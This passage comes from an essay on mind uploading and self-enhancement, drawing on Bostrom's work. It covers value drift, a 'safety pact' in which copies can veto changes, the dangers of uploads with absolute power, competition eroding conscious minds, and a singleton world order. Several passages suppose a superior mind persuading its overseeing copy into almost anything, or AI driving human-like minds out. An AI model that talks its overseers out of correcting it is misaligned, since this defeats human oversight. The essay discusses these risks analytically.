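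He adds that engineers might adjust an upload's values, and that enhancement could have unforeseen effects. There is good medical reason to take the second risk seriously. Weintraub and colleagues reported in 2010 that 17% of Parkinson's patients on drugs that imitate dopamine had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7% of patients who weren't on them. In 1993 Brunner and colleagues traced violent outbursts by several men in one Dutch family to a single-letter change in one gene.

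Both the drugs and the mutation show that a small change to the brain's chemistry can alter what a person wants. Neither is much like a careful enhancement, since the drugs were meant to help people move and the mutation disabled an enzyme completely. Restoring a saved copy would help only if somebody noticed the change and the upload agreed to reverse it.

Small shifts in values could also add up. Suppose each of 100 enhancements moves an upload's values by one unit. If the shifts go in random directions, they partly cancel out, and she ends up about 10 units from where she started, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of shifts. If they all go in the same direction, she ends up 100 units away. The mind that approves each change has already been through all the earlier ones.

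Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggests a "safety pact". Before changing herself, an upload makes a copy and gives it the power to undo the change if it dislikes the result. This would work best if each copy compared her with the original, because copies that compared her only with the previous version could approve a hundred small shifts in a row. But an unenhanced copy might not understand a mind a thousand times as able as itself, and that mind could probably talk it into almost anything.

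Even perfectly preserved values might not be good enough. Stalin's values were human values, and an exact upload of him would have them too. Most people are decent to others partly because they have roughly equal abilities and live among laws, locks and police. None of that would restrain an upload who was far more intelligent than everyone else. We understand human faults well in people with ordinary powers, but what we know about people with absolute power suggests that they often abuse it.

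Other uploads could pose the same danger. Someone who had enhanced herself far beyond any living person could still be helpless against a ruthless upload who had gone ten times further. To be safe, uploads might need a police force more capable than any of them, probably an AI they could trust completely. People who favour uploading because they doubt that anyone can build trustworthy AI would then still need such an AI.

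### What competition could do to uploads

Competition might push every upload's values in the same direction. Bostrom imagines uploads who can buy mental skills from each other. One stops doing arithmetic because a specialist module is cheaper, then hires modules to put her thoughts into words and, finally, to make her personal decisions. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, enjoy it but earn less and gradually lose out to the others.

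Perhaps neither the modules nor the systems they form would be conscious, which could lead to the civilisation without consciousness that Assadi mentions. In a milder version, the workers are conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work, because uploads who spend time on friendship, music or jokes can't compete.

Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that the things people evolved to enjoy, such as wit and music, will always be useful. They may have helped our ancestors show that they were healthy and clever, much as a peacock's tail shows its health. Uploads reproduce by copying, so they don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their minds directly instead of relying on such displays.

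A small advantage would be enough. Suppose uploads who have given up everything but work start with 1% of all wealth and increase it by 10% a year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 5%. They would own half of all wealth after about a century. The others might still be richer than ever, but Bostrom would call even this a disaster, because these uploads would use up resources that could have supported lives worth living.

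He doesn't predict that any of this will happen. Mental modules might work well only with the ones they developed alongside, in which case whole minds would remain efficient. But that would protect these minds only from competition by other uploads. Purpose-built AI isn't made of human modules, so it could still drive human-like minds out.

Trying to prevent such minds from arising would probably fail. Enhancement and learning have unpredictable effects, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure and copy themselves as often as they could. A society could prevent such minds only by banning almost all change.

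Bostrom prefers to change which kinds of minds succeed. A government could tax outsourced thinking and use the money to support minds that still have experiences and interests of their own. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals and eventually lose to them. So he thinks only a "singleton" could make this work, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that enforced itself.

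He acknowledges that a singleton could also become a permanent global tyranny. Assadi sets less demanding conditions for avoiding an evolutionary future, since he thinks separate states might avoid it through strong coordination or good defences.

### Enhancing less or becoming something else

An upload who keeps most of her original mind will therefore trail the machines, because its slow parts will hold her back. She may match them if she replaces nearly all of it, but by then there may be little left of her.

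The best reply is that people already change enormously over a lifetime. A woman of eighty has forgotten most of what happened to her at six. She has different beliefs, abilities and friends, and much of what she wanted most as a girl would bore her. The girl might have been horrified to learn that she would lose interest in her toys, but nobody concludes that she died. A superintelligent upload might look back on her human life the way the woman looks back on her childhood.

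The comparison with growing up is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that a person can't survive great change, but it is a weaker reason to expect the change to be good. Billions of people have grown up, so parents know roughly what their children will become, and the children end up with human minds much like their parents'. Nobody has become a thousand times as able as a human. Children also grow up among adults who can correct them, while the first upload enhanced that far would have nobody to guide it who had already been through the change.

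Growing up takes decades, too, which gives people time to fit each change into the rest of their lives. Suppose an upload needed 20 replacements and waited after each one to find out whether she still loved the same people. Waiting two years each time instead of six months would stretch the process from 10 years to 40. With AI doubling in ability every year, the extra 30 years would put her about a billion times further behind.

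If there is a technological ceiling, however, going slowly only delays her catching up, provided somebody protects her and her property in the meantime. She could take a thousand years and stop whenever she disliked what she was becoming, though stopping early would leave her less capable than the machines.
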